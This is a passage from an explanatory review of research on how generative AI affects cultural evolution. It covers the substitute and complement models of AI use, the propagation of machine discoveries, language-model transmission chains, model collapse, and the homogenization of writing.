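*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to generative AI. A student uses AI as a complement if she asks it for suggestions and then writes her own essay, and as a substitute if she has it write the essay. Zhong and colleagues assume that both uses make good work easier to match, which lowers *a*, and make people's results more alike, which lowers *b*. In their main comparison, using AI as a complement lowers *a* by 20% and *b* by 5%, while using it as a substitute lowers both by 50%.

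Zhong and colleagues start from *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and 1,000 people. In Henrich's equation, these values give growth of 2.74 per generation without AI, 2.76 if everyone uses AI as a complement and 1.37 if everyone uses it as a substitute. The simulations fit this pattern, with populations that took up the substitute ahead at first and those that took up the complement overtaking them after 18 generations.

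Individuals nevertheless have good reason to choose the substitute. The average learner's result differs from the master's by −*a* + 0.577*b*, which is −0.71 without AI, −0.53 with the complement and −0.36 with the substitute. Others see that people who let AI do the work get better results, and payoff bias leads them to do the same. This later harms everyone, because the next generation has fewer exceptional results to copy. When people could compare themselves with anyone in the population, the substitute took over.

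Zhong and colleagues suggest that cultural group selection could prevent this. They divided the population into three groups, one that began without AI and two in which 10% of people began with the complement or the substitute. In a run where 85% of people's encounters were reserved for their own group, the complement eventually spread to all three groups. In 100 further runs, it prevailed only when more than about 90% of encounters were reserved in this way. Few professions or countries are that isolated from each other's software, so this protection seems weak.

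The result also depends on the starting values. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, five learners are enough for skill to grow. Copying is already so accurate that improving it adds little, while variety matters a great deal. If an AI halves *a* and lowers *b* by 40%, growth in this easy skill with 1,000 learners falls from 2.74 to 1.75. For the hard skill in the table, with *a* = 7 and *b* = 1, the same AI doubles growth from 0.49 to 0.99. Zhong and colleagues likewise find that the complement is less likely to have the advantage in skills such as advanced mathematics. They say they chose values for the group simulations from the range in which the complement could be better for the group in the long run. The simulations therefore show how such a trap would work, but not how common it is.

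Larger populations lose more from reduced variety, because *b* multiplies the logarithm of *N*. The simulations show the same pattern, although one passage in the paper's supplement states the opposite.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support and that AI might also speed up each round of learning. If people using the substitute completed two rounds in the time others took for one, its disadvantage in the main comparison would disappear. Whether AI makes people's work more alike is a separate empirical question.

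### Recommenders and the reach of learning

AI can also affect *N*, the number of people who learn from one another. If a hundred potters saw only each other's work, their level of the hard skill in the table would fall by 1.8 per generation. If a video site connected them with 900 others, it would rise by 0.49 per generation.

In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, Agnieszka Czaplicka and colleagues (2025) simulated people who invent things, learn from their contacts in a social network, and learn through a simple algorithm that passes information between people. Culture accumulated most when people learned both from contacts and through the algorithm. The algorithm made more difference in sparse networks, where people have few contacts, and the best balance between the two kinds of learning depended on how dense the network was.

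A simple algorithm of this kind is very different from a commercial feed. In Henrich's model, learners benefit from a large population because they can find its most skilled member. A feed that ranks videos by how long people watch may instead lead a thousand potters to the same entertaining but mediocre video, so that having more people to learn from doesn't lead them to anyone better.

### The reward-network experiment

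So far the skills have all come from people, and AI has only helped to pass them on. A machine can also discover something that people have missed. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would learn such a discovery and keep passing it on once the machine was no longer involved.

The 1,155 participants played a game on networks of 12 nodes joined by 30 links, each worth between −50 and 400 points. Players made ten moves and could see only the links leading out of their current node. An obvious strategy was to take the largest reward at every step, which earned at most 2,000 points from ten links worth 200 each. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400, seven of which brought the total to 2,650. Most people dislike taking a loss, so Brinkmann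 and colleagues expected few to find this strategy.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human. The machines had trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people practised on six in the same time. During training, the program first settled on the obvious approach and only later found the better one.

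Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated each solution and then tried the same network alone. Finally, they solved four more networks, and the next generation could study their solutions. Nobody saw the same network in more than one round, so players had to learn the general strategy rather than memorise routes.

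Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first people to choose a demonstrator chose a machine. In all 15 of these populations, people in the next generation learned the strategy, and in nine it lasted to the end. By then, a chain of demonstrators led back from every player in the mixed populations to a machine. Between about 30% and 50% of the players in each later generation described the strategy in writing, although they knew nobody in the next generation would read it, so they evidently understood the strategy and were not just repeating moves.

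In the generation after the machines, players in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more per network than those in the human-only ones. Three generations later, in the last generation, the benefit was still clear but had fallen by more than 40%, to 229 points.

### What a machine's discovery needs

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's strategy to change how people solve problems. The strategy must be hard for people to discover, or they would find it without help. People must be able to learn it and pass it on. It must also be visibly better, so that they choose to copy it. A simulation supported this account. Machines that discovered strategies 1,000 times as readily as people had a lasting effect when learners copied the best performer, but not when they copied someone at random.

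The researchers' pilot experiments show how narrow the range can be. People found simple strategies on their own and could not learn those that required long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers designed the final task to fall between these extremes. Because they assigned participants to populations at random, the experiment is strong evidence that people can adopt and preserve a machine's discovery, but it cannot show how many real discoveries fall within this range.

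The game was also unusually favourable to learning. It displayed every player's average score, and Brinkmann and colleagues had removed the networks on which the short-sighted strategy did better, about 9% of the total. Part of each player's bonus depended on how well that player's learners did. A doctor who wants to learn from a diagnostic program has no such scores to consult, and may not find out for months whether the program was right.

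"Kept to the end" is also a modest standard. A population met it if at least one person in each generation scored above 2,000, and only four generations followed the machines. All 15 mixed populations had the strategy in the first of these generations and nine still had it three generations later, a loss of about 16% per generation. If that rate continued, fewer than two of the nine would still have it after another ten generations. Populations of more than eight people would probably do better, since one skilled player is enough to preserve a strategy for others to copy.

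### Learning from Go programs

The improvement in professional Go after AlphaGo suggests that the same conditions can hold outside the laboratory. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the new moves players tried after AlphaGo were more likely to be good than those tried before it.

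Players kept exploring even after they had an excellent and easy-to-use source of answers, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Rogers' village. AlphaGo had also done some exploring, so its knowledge did not depend on how many people were still investigating. But the Go evidence comes from comparing periods, and other things changed as well, including how easily players could study each other's games online. Brinkmann and colleagues also cite work suggesting that some changes in opening moves look less unusual in light of the game's longer history. In a more direct test, researchers extracted strategic concepts from a chess program, and grandmasters could apply them after seeing only a few examples.

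AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is far better at the task than people are, but Brinkmann and colleagues note that it has not yet given biologists new intuitions of their own. Biologists use its predictions and remain dependent on the program. They may have little reason to want anything else, since a correct protein structure is useful even if nobody could have worked it out unaided.

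Go players have a stronger incentive to learn from AI than accountants or programmers do, because tournament rules forbid them to consult a program during a game. Accountants and programmers usually face no such rule and can let the machine do the work every time. A strategy may then never become part of what people know, even if it is learnable and visibly better, because nobody needs to learn it.

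## Whether ideas keep their form when language models pass them on

People who use a language model to summarise, translate or reword an idea rely on it to pass the idea on accurately. If the model keeps each version much as it was, the versions that people prefer and share most will spread through selection, but if it rebuilds everything in its own way, all versions will drift towards its defaults, whatever people prefer.

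The balance between these two forces depends on how often a rewrite removes the feature people prefer. Suppose readers share a cautious version of a health tip 1.2 times as often as a blunt one, and a chatbot rewrites the tip each time it is shared. If the chatbot drops the caution with probability *u* and never adds it, each cautious copy leads to 1.2(1 − *u*) new cautious copies, while each blunt copy leads to one new blunt copy. The cautious version can last only if the chatbot drops the caution in fewer than one rewrite in six. Researchers have begun to measure how much models change what they pass on.

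### From chains of people to chains of models

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain in 1932 to study how people change a story or picture as they reproduce it from memory. As in the game of telephone, each person receives the material only from the one before. Later researchers used the method to find out which kinds of content survive best. For *From Storytelling to Facebook*, 1,080 people in Britain retold short stories in chains of three, a standard length that researchers consider enough to show which content people tend to preserve. One story was about an outbreak of disease at a hospital. Half of its chains started with a version that blamed contaminated faeces, and the others with a version that replaced the faeces with a neutral detail.

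Chains can also reveal preferences too weak to notice in one person. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which each participant learned a made-up language from the previous participant's output. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran the first such test on a language model in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise material from five studies of people, then to summarise its own summary, for three steps in all. They ran each chain five times. ChatGPT kept the same kinds of content as people had. In a story about a woman flying to Australia, it kept more of the bad news (a neighbour with a nasty cold) than of the good news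 (a move to business class). When a man in a story "takes" an old woman's bag, it usually described this as theft. It also favoured content that fit gender stereotypes, social information, and warnings, such as one that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles.

ChatGPT differed from people in some details. It preferred gossip to other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. People had also at first kept more of the details that broke gender stereotypes and only later favoured those that fitted, while ChatGPT favoured stereotypes from the start. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's preferences to its training text, which people's own preferences had already filtered. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, takes the result as a sign that the preferences people show in the laboratory also shape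 culture outside it.

### What a newer model keeps

Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected later models to have most of the same preferences. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a much newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on different material. They told the model to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, repeated this for 100 steps, and ran each chain 100 times.

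One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details, of which about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Quotations, percentages and hedges, including a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", mostly disappeared within a few steps. Hedges had a half-life of one step. By the reasoning about the health tip, a hedged claim that loses its hedge in half of all rewrites can last only if people share it more than twice as often as the unhedged version. Selection by readers is rarely that strong, but it could easily affect which cities people read about, because the city's name always survived.

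The model made tentative passages firmer and assertive ones milder, as one would expect if it has an attractor for certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to extremely assertive. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended near 4.4. Those that started out assertive still ended slightly higher, at about 4.5 compared with 4.3.

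Some emotions survived much better than others. The researchers wrote five posts about leaving a job, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry, but only 4% of the disgusted ones still read as disgusted. Most of the posts that started out disgusted now sounded hopeful. When people retold urban legends, by contrast, disgusting details survived better. The result also fits poorly with the earlier ChatGPT's bias toward bad news. The change of model may not be the only reason, because the two model studies also used different instructions, and one compared details within a story while the other compared whole posts.

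For some emotions, the last step had a larger effect than the previous hundred. When Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to write the message for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and more than half of the anxious posts now expressed hope. A pipeline may therefore preserve a complaint as models pass it to each other but still soften it when writing for a person.

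The model rewrote every text, but which ideas it dropped depended on what else the text contained. The researchers gave it four arguments about zoning and four about a controversial campus speaker, half of them of a kind that people find strong. When all four arguments on an issue appeared together, the final texts contained 25% of the key ideas from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. When each argument was passed on alone, its strength made little difference. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well.

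All 100 runs started from the same few texts, so they show how consistently the model treats this library article and these posts, but provide little evidence of how it treats others. A language model also did much of the scoring. People read some of the results, in groups of about 200 for each kind of text. They found the retransmitted versions more polished and credible than the originals but less balanced, and remembered fewer facts from them.

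### How strongly models pull

A drift towards 4.4 from both directions suggests an attractor, and an earlier study had developed a way to measure one. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps, with five runs for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 human-written texts. The instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. Programs then scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

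For each property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the final score to the initial one:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

The folk tale with a wolf and a bear followed an equation of this kind. The attractor is at *I*/(1 − *s*), and each application of the equation shrinks the distance from it by a fraction 1 − *s*. Perez and colleagues call these two quantities the attractor's position and strength. They measured strength over the whole chain, so a strength of 0.4 would mean the distance shrank by 40% over 50 steps, or about 1% per step.

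An attractor appeared in every combination of model, instruction and property. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one. Among the properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors, and almost every chain soon became polite. By contrast, the original spread of positivity largely survived when models rephrased texts. The direction of change in text length also varied by model, as GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

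The results after one step often did not predict the results after fifty. When models were told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine steps. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, most of the change came in the first step. The two results are compatible because a short summary leaves little to remove the second time, while a model that writes a new story at every step can keep changing the text.

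Developers' choices affect the attractors too. In two models that Perez and colleagues tested, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthened the pull towards low toxicity and weakened the pull on reading difficulty. The researchers suggest that training strengthens a pull where people's preferences are strong and uniform, and weakens it where preferences vary.

Strong attraction means a slope *s* near zero, where the initial score no longer predicts the final one, but the final scores may still differ widely from each other. With two of the Llama models, for example, positivity ended up in two clusters. Strong attraction is also less surprising when a model is told to continue a story than when it is told to paraphrase one, because a continuation doesn't have to keep the original tone. The four scores don't measure content, so a folk tale could keep its length and positivity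 but lose one of its characters.

### Loops and endless rewording

A chain can stabilize in one respect while it keeps changing in another. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tracked the exact wording of 450 opening sentences from book, film-script and news collections as four models rephrased each one 50 times. They also tested repeated translation into another language and back.

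The outcome depended mainly on how the model picked its words. When it always took the most probable next word, chains soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the model drew words at random according to their probabilities, chains produced many more versions. GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 steps, depending on the source of the text.

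Geng and colleagues extended the GPT-4o-mini chains to 500 steps. Between steps 451 and 500, at least two thirds of the chains were still producing sentences that had not appeared before, while about 5% to 11% had narrowed to three forms or fewer. Longer opening sentences generally led to more variety, and so did alternating between two prompts. Google Translate, which gives nearly the same output each time for the same input, produced far fewer versions than GPT-4o-mini when translating back and forth.

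This is compatible with attractors, because the theorem about chains of learners implies only that long-run proportions settle, not that a chain stops changing. Most of the long chains kept returning to a core of about ten sentences, with occasional new ones. Counting exact wordings also overstates variety, since swapping "begin" for "start" counts as a new sentence. A chain can keep producing new wordings after it has lost the hedge or the joke that made the original worth repeating.

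### When the chain runs through training

The model stayed the same in all these experiments. If developers train new models on text that older models wrote, the defaults can change as well. This training can lead to model collapse, in which models lose rare forms and eventually quality.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a very small model, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the first model continued it with inaccurate text about architecture. Nine generations later, a model continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

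Chance alone can remove rare forms. Suppose a model writes 50,000 passages, and a certain idiom has a one in 50,000 chance of appearing in each. The probability that it appears in none of them is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%. The idiom is then missing from the next model's new training text, so in this simple account that model cannot produce it. If the idiom does appear, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next round. Overall, the chance that it disappears within ten rounds is about 84%. This process is called drift, and it can also remove a dish from a town's cooking. Shumailov and colleagues add that errors also arise because a model may be too simple to represent the text it learns from, and because training methods have their own biases.

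Common forms are much less likely to be lost. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that warnings about collapse often leave out how long it would take. In the simple model of chance losses, the expected time until only one form remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. With two equally common forms and 50,000 passages, that would take roughly 69,000 rounds of training. They conclude that, if this model is taken at face value, total collapse is virtually no threat at present. The early loss of rare forms is a more realistic concern, particularly for dialects and minority customs with few written records.

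Shumailov and colleagues had found that keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round led to only minor damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then questioned the assumption that each model's output replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they let machine-written text accumulate alongside the human text, and collapse no longer occurred. Accumulation is closer to what happens on the internet, where old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reviews proofs that mixing in human data limits collapse for many kinds of model. Larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, according to work cited in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

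### How much human text is enough

Keeping old human text preserves old forms, but a culture also needs new ones. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, analyse a process in which new human text and machine-written text both arrive in every round. Developers often make models favour probable words more strongly than the training text justifies, and the equations account for this.

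A case with two forms shows how this works. Suppose people use the rarer form 20% of the time, and *m* human passages arrive for every machine-written one. If a model has learned to use the rare form with probability *x*, a common setting (a "temperature" below 1) makes it write that form less often than *x*. At a temperature of one half, it writes the form with probability *t*(*x*) = *x*²/(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²). The form's share then settles where

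*x* = [*t*(*x*) + 0.2*m*]/(1 + *m*)

| Human passages per machine-written passage | Share at which the rare form settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 17% |

Fresh human text keeps the form from disappearing in every case, but even four human passages for each machine-written one don't bring its share back to 20%. At a temperature of 1, *t*(*x*) equals *x*, and the share settles at 20% however small the supply of human text. A small, steady supply is therefore enough to offset chance losses on average, but countering a constant bias towards common forms takes much more.

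Marchi and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing that models stay close to this settled state takes more human text than an earlier analysis implied. That analysis used ordinary geometric distance, which makes very different models look alike when there are many possible outputs. If two models share no words, and each uses its own half of the vocabulary evenly, the distance between them is 1.41 when there are two words but only 0.02 when there are 10,000. In the cases the paper works through, the ratio of human to machine text required for the new guarantee grows faster than the square of the number of possible outputs, so no developer could supply enough human text for a real language. A smaller amount may well be enough in practice, since the theorem doesn't show that anything less would fail.

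### Filtering for usefulness

Developers can also choose which machine-written text to train on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether such selection preserves the structure of language. They drew on work by the linguist Simon Kirby and colleagues, who found that chains of learners tend to simplify a language until it is easy to learn but useless, because, for example, one word stands for many things. When people also had to use the language to communicate, it kept enough distinctions to be useful and stayed systematic.

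Guo and colleagues started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text and trained models for ten generations, each on text written by the previous one. They trained every generation from the same original model, so that only the text could cause changes. In one set of chains they kept all the text, in another a random 70%, and in a third the 70% that a larger model scored as most useful. A passage counted as useful if a reader could answer questions about it, it didn't contradict itself, and it kept its meaning when summarized.

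The main measure was compositional structure, meaning how far sentences with similar meanings also have similar forms. "Anna lent a bike to Tom" and "The museum lent a painting to the school" describe the same kind of event and have the same grammar, so pairs like this raise the score. Collections of human writing scored 0.43 on average. With Llama 2 7B, the scores were:

| Generation | No filter | Usefulness filter |
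|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Random filtering made almost no difference, with a score of 0.33 after ten generations. The random filter discarded just as many passages, so the original filter's effect came from which passages it kept. If copying errors simply piled up, the score would have declined steadily instead of rising at first. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to the model making language more regular, and the later fall to the loss of distinctions that no one needed to preserve.

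To check that the rise did not come from tidying up messy text, they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already very regular. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. A rise of 0.02 in five runs is weak evidence for their explanation. The final scores are more informative. Chains that began at 0.41 and 0.52 ended with nearly the same score, as we would expect if the model's own tendencies had come to matter more than the starting text.

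Without a filter, rare grammatical constructions, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared first. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular verbs also became regular. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, though "went" mostly survived. Much the same happens in human languages, where people hear common irregular verbs often enough to remember them. The usefulness filter slowed this change. With the filter, regular forms rose from 62% to 71% of the verbs tested, compared with 87% without it.

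So selection can act on material that models rebuild, as Henrich and Boyd argued for human culture, but it preserves only what the selector rewards. In these experiments the selector was another language model, and the filtered text ended up more systematic than human writing. A check with a model from a different family gave similar results, but nobody tested whether people found the filtered text more useful. The experiments used small models from 2023, with five runs per condition, and added no human text after the first round. Developers now train far larger models on mixed and heavily filtered data, so the order in which forms disappear may apply to current models better than the speed at which they disappear.

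### People in the chain

Nearly all these designs leave out the people who would normally handle a text between one model and the next. An editor may restore a missing hedge or replace a phrase that sounds like a chatbot. Someone who asks for three summaries and posts one may choose the most entertaining rather than the most accurate. People also add information that no model could get from the text alone, such as what happened at last night's council meeting.

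In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that including one person in an otherwise all-AI chain made the stories more varied, especially when that person did the planning or the final revision. People were more likely to remove or transform what they received, while the AI agents tended to keep and elaborate it. Models can therefore sometimes preserve ideas more faithfully than people do. Although a model told to summarise will drop a hedge, one told to improve a story may keep a plot that a human writer would have discarded.

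Real texts also rarely pass through 100 rewrites in a row. For a typical email or news summary, the losses that matter most happen in the first step or two, and a reader who still has the original can check for them.

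## Whether AI use makes culture less varied

A model that pulls every text towards its own defaults also makes the texts more alike. This matters because selection needs differences to work on. Price's equation gives a rough idea of the effect. If people's success rises linearly with some trait, with slope *β*, the covariance between success and the trait is *β* times the trait's variance. Halving the variance therefore halves the amount by which selection can change the trait in each round. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that groups also need members who differ in language, perspective and reasoning to be creative and solve problems well. A uniform culture has few alternatives to try when conditions change, though uniformity is sometimes useful, as when drivers all keep to the same side of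 the road.

Soups can vary within one cook's repertoire, between cooks in a town, and between towns. AI can increase one kind of variety while reducing another. If a chatbot teaches every cook in two towns the same twenty recipes, each cook's repertoire grows, but the cooks and the towns become more alike.

AI may also narrow a single person's choices. The computational social scientist Sandra Matz thinks it tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences", according to CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*. Most of the research, though, compares people with each other.

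### More original stories in a more uniform set

Suppose ten people each write a story about a lighthouse. A judge scores a story's originality as the share of earlier lighthouse stories that had a different plot. Of those earlier stories, 30% were about ghosts, 30% about shipwrecks, 20% about smugglers and 20% about lonely keepers. Working alone, the ten writers choose plots in the same proportions, and their average score is 0.74.

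Now a chatbot suggests that the keeper receives letters from the future, an idea nobody has used before. Seven writers use it and score 1 each. The other three write about a ghost, a shipwreck and smugglers, and score 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The average rises to 0.92, but the chance that two stories picked at random have the same plot rises from 18% to 47%. The judge misses this because she compares each story with past stories and not with the other nine. Once readers have seen the idea a few times, it will no longer seem original.

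In 2024, an early experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that ideas from an AI could make short stories more novel but also more alike. Of the 293 writers, some worked alone, some could see one AI idea, and some could see up to five. *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee 2026), a Korean article on the research, gives the main figures. Six hundred readers rated the stories of writers who could see up to five ideas 8.1% more novel than those of writers who worked alone. The gain was about 10.7% for writers who had been less creative to begin with. But the stories in both AI groups resembled each other more than the unaided stories did. The increase in similarity was 10.7% of the range of similarity among the unaided stories when writers could see one idea, and 8.9% when they could see up to five.

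Writers who want good reviews have a strong reason to accept the idea, because the loss of variety is spread across all the stories and hardly affects any one of them.

### A small average effect

Later experiments mostly agree that people produce more similar work when they use AI. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who used AI with people who didn't. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase of 0.334 standard deviations. If both groups' similarity scores follow bell curves of the same width, then about 59% of the time a random AI-assisted work would be more like its peers than a random unassisted work is like its own, compared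 with 50% if AI had no effect.

The effect was strongest when the task limited the possible answers. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of ideas for improving public transport, as opposed to creative uses for a paperclip. A few studies compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and also found a small effect. A few others tested people again after they had stopped using AI, and found that their ideas were still more alike. Larger studies could show whether people carry something they learned from the model into their own work, or whether the similarity lies only in the text the model supplied.

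Using a different company's chatbot may not add much variety. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Dolan reports that individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which probably explains part of the similarity.

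The difference in variety is large when AI does all the writing. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, each story passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Some stories were written by a chain of six people, one per stage, and others by a chain of six separate instances of GPT-4 Turbo. Readers rated the AI stories higher for creativity, at an average of 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories. But variety, measured as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt, was 0.19 for the AI stories and 0.53 for the human ones. Two separate AI chains both produced a story about a researcher for whom a conscious AI makes up for the loss of his daughter. Given the same prompt, one human chain wrote about an AI happily becoming conscious, and another wrote about scientists who fear that an AI will become conscious.

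People made stories more alike as well. Variety in the human chains fell by 0.11 between the draft and the final version, partly because revisers changed off-topic drafts to fit the prompt. Variety in the AI chains rose by 0.02, mainly through rewording. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so the gap may be different for current models.

### Measuring published writing

Experiments can show that AI makes a set of stories more alike, but not whether the effect is large enough to notice in what people publish. To find out, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tracked more than 880,000 Reddit stories, American local news texts and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onwards. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated how much the scores varied each month. Their paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, was published in *Nature Human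 Behaviour* in August 2026.

The variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. It was already falling for abstracts, and then fell faster. The researchers also used a program that detects AI-written text to test whether months with more of this text came before falls in variance. They did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not clearly for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data.

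A second study by the same group gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. This reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the model, the instruction and the kind of text, except that variance rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The texts mostly kept their meaning, with 87% of the rewritten versions scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

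These percentages measure the fall in variance when a model rewrites every text, so they do not show how far variety has fallen in the world. They also correspond to fairly modest changes in each text. If a rewrite moves each text a fraction *f* of the way towards a common point, the variance shrinks to (1 − *f*)² of its original value. A 21% fall therefore requires moving each text 11% of the way, and a 50% fall requires 29%.

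Rewriting also removed clues about who had written a text. Programs that guess an author's traits became less accurate by six percentage points on average, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). They guessed age little better than chance. When they were wrong, they more often took the author for someone older, male and a supporter of the Democrats. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting erased some known links between wording and personality but not others. Neurotic people's texts still contained more negative words, but outgoing people's texts no longer clearly contained more pronouns.

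### Why some measures of variety have risen

Not every measure of variety has fallen. In *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) studied millions of abstracts in all subjects from the same preprint site. The number of different words used each month grew faster after 2023 than expected from earlier trends. They conclude that language models do not currently seem to be reducing the variety of words.

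Part of this growth could reflect a larger number of papers, since more text contains more different words. The analysis adjusted for the year but not for the number of abstracts. The rate at which new words appear as the text gets longer also rose, but only slightly. In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5's answers to questions were a little less varied than people's. By the researchers' formula, a thousandfold increase in text would multiply the number of different words by about 41 for people and 37 for GPT-3.5.

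The rise in vocabulary and the fall in variance can both be real, because the first concerns the whole pool of words and the second concerns differences between texts. A partly adopted technology can also raise variety for a time. Suppose a model halves the variance among the texts it rewrites, and its unusual style shifts their average by one standard deviation. If the original variance is 1 and a share *u* of all texts go through the model, the overall variance is:

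(1 − *u*) + 0.5*u* + *u*(1 − *u*)

The last term comes from the difference between rewritten and untouched texts. In this invented example, variance is 6% higher than before when the model rewrites a quarter of the texts, back to its original level when it rewrites half, and 50% lower when it rewrites all of them. An early rise in variance therefore doesn't rule out a later fall.

In September 2026, *Nature* ran a feature on whether AI is making culture uniform. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a summary of the feature in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles. The analysis found that since ChatGPT's release, researchers have been publishing more papers, and the papers have become more alike in content and style. This fits the fall in variance better than the growth in vocabulary. But this trend, like the others, is not enough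 on its own to separate the effect of AI from that of changing research topics.

### Differences between societies

AI can also make societies more alike. 刘 describes a study of Indian and American writers in which an AI's writing suggestions made people within each country write more alike and made the Indians' wording more American. The AI reduced Diwali and other Indian traditions to generic descriptions.

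AI suggestions can make writing less varied even if the AI treats everyone's writing the same way. Suppose a scale of writing styles puts the model's default at 0, the average American writer at 2 and the average Indian writer at 10. If suggestions move everyone a fifth of the way towards the default, the average American ends up at 1.6 and the average Indian at 8. The gap narrows from 8 to 6.4, and the Indian writer moves five times as far. Most people use a model's default settings, so societies whose styles are far from the default could lose the most of what makes their writing distinctive.

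The same words also seem to be spreading across languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with what the journalists had written. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of 100,000 AI endings but only 16 of the originals. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, which include Korean, Finnish and Tamil.

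Juzek then checked whether news writing had changed. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 words that the model overused most became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Across all 34 languages, their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The change varied widely between languages, with a rise of 89% in Romanian.

The evidence that AI caused the rise is weaker than in the podcast study, which compared each word with a constructed stand-in. The news itself also changed between the two periods. A shared preference for "emphasize" does not prove that languages are losing variety either, because a newly popular word may be used alongside older ones without replacing them. Juzek cites a study of English-language news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence that articles had become more alike.

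### Whether people resist

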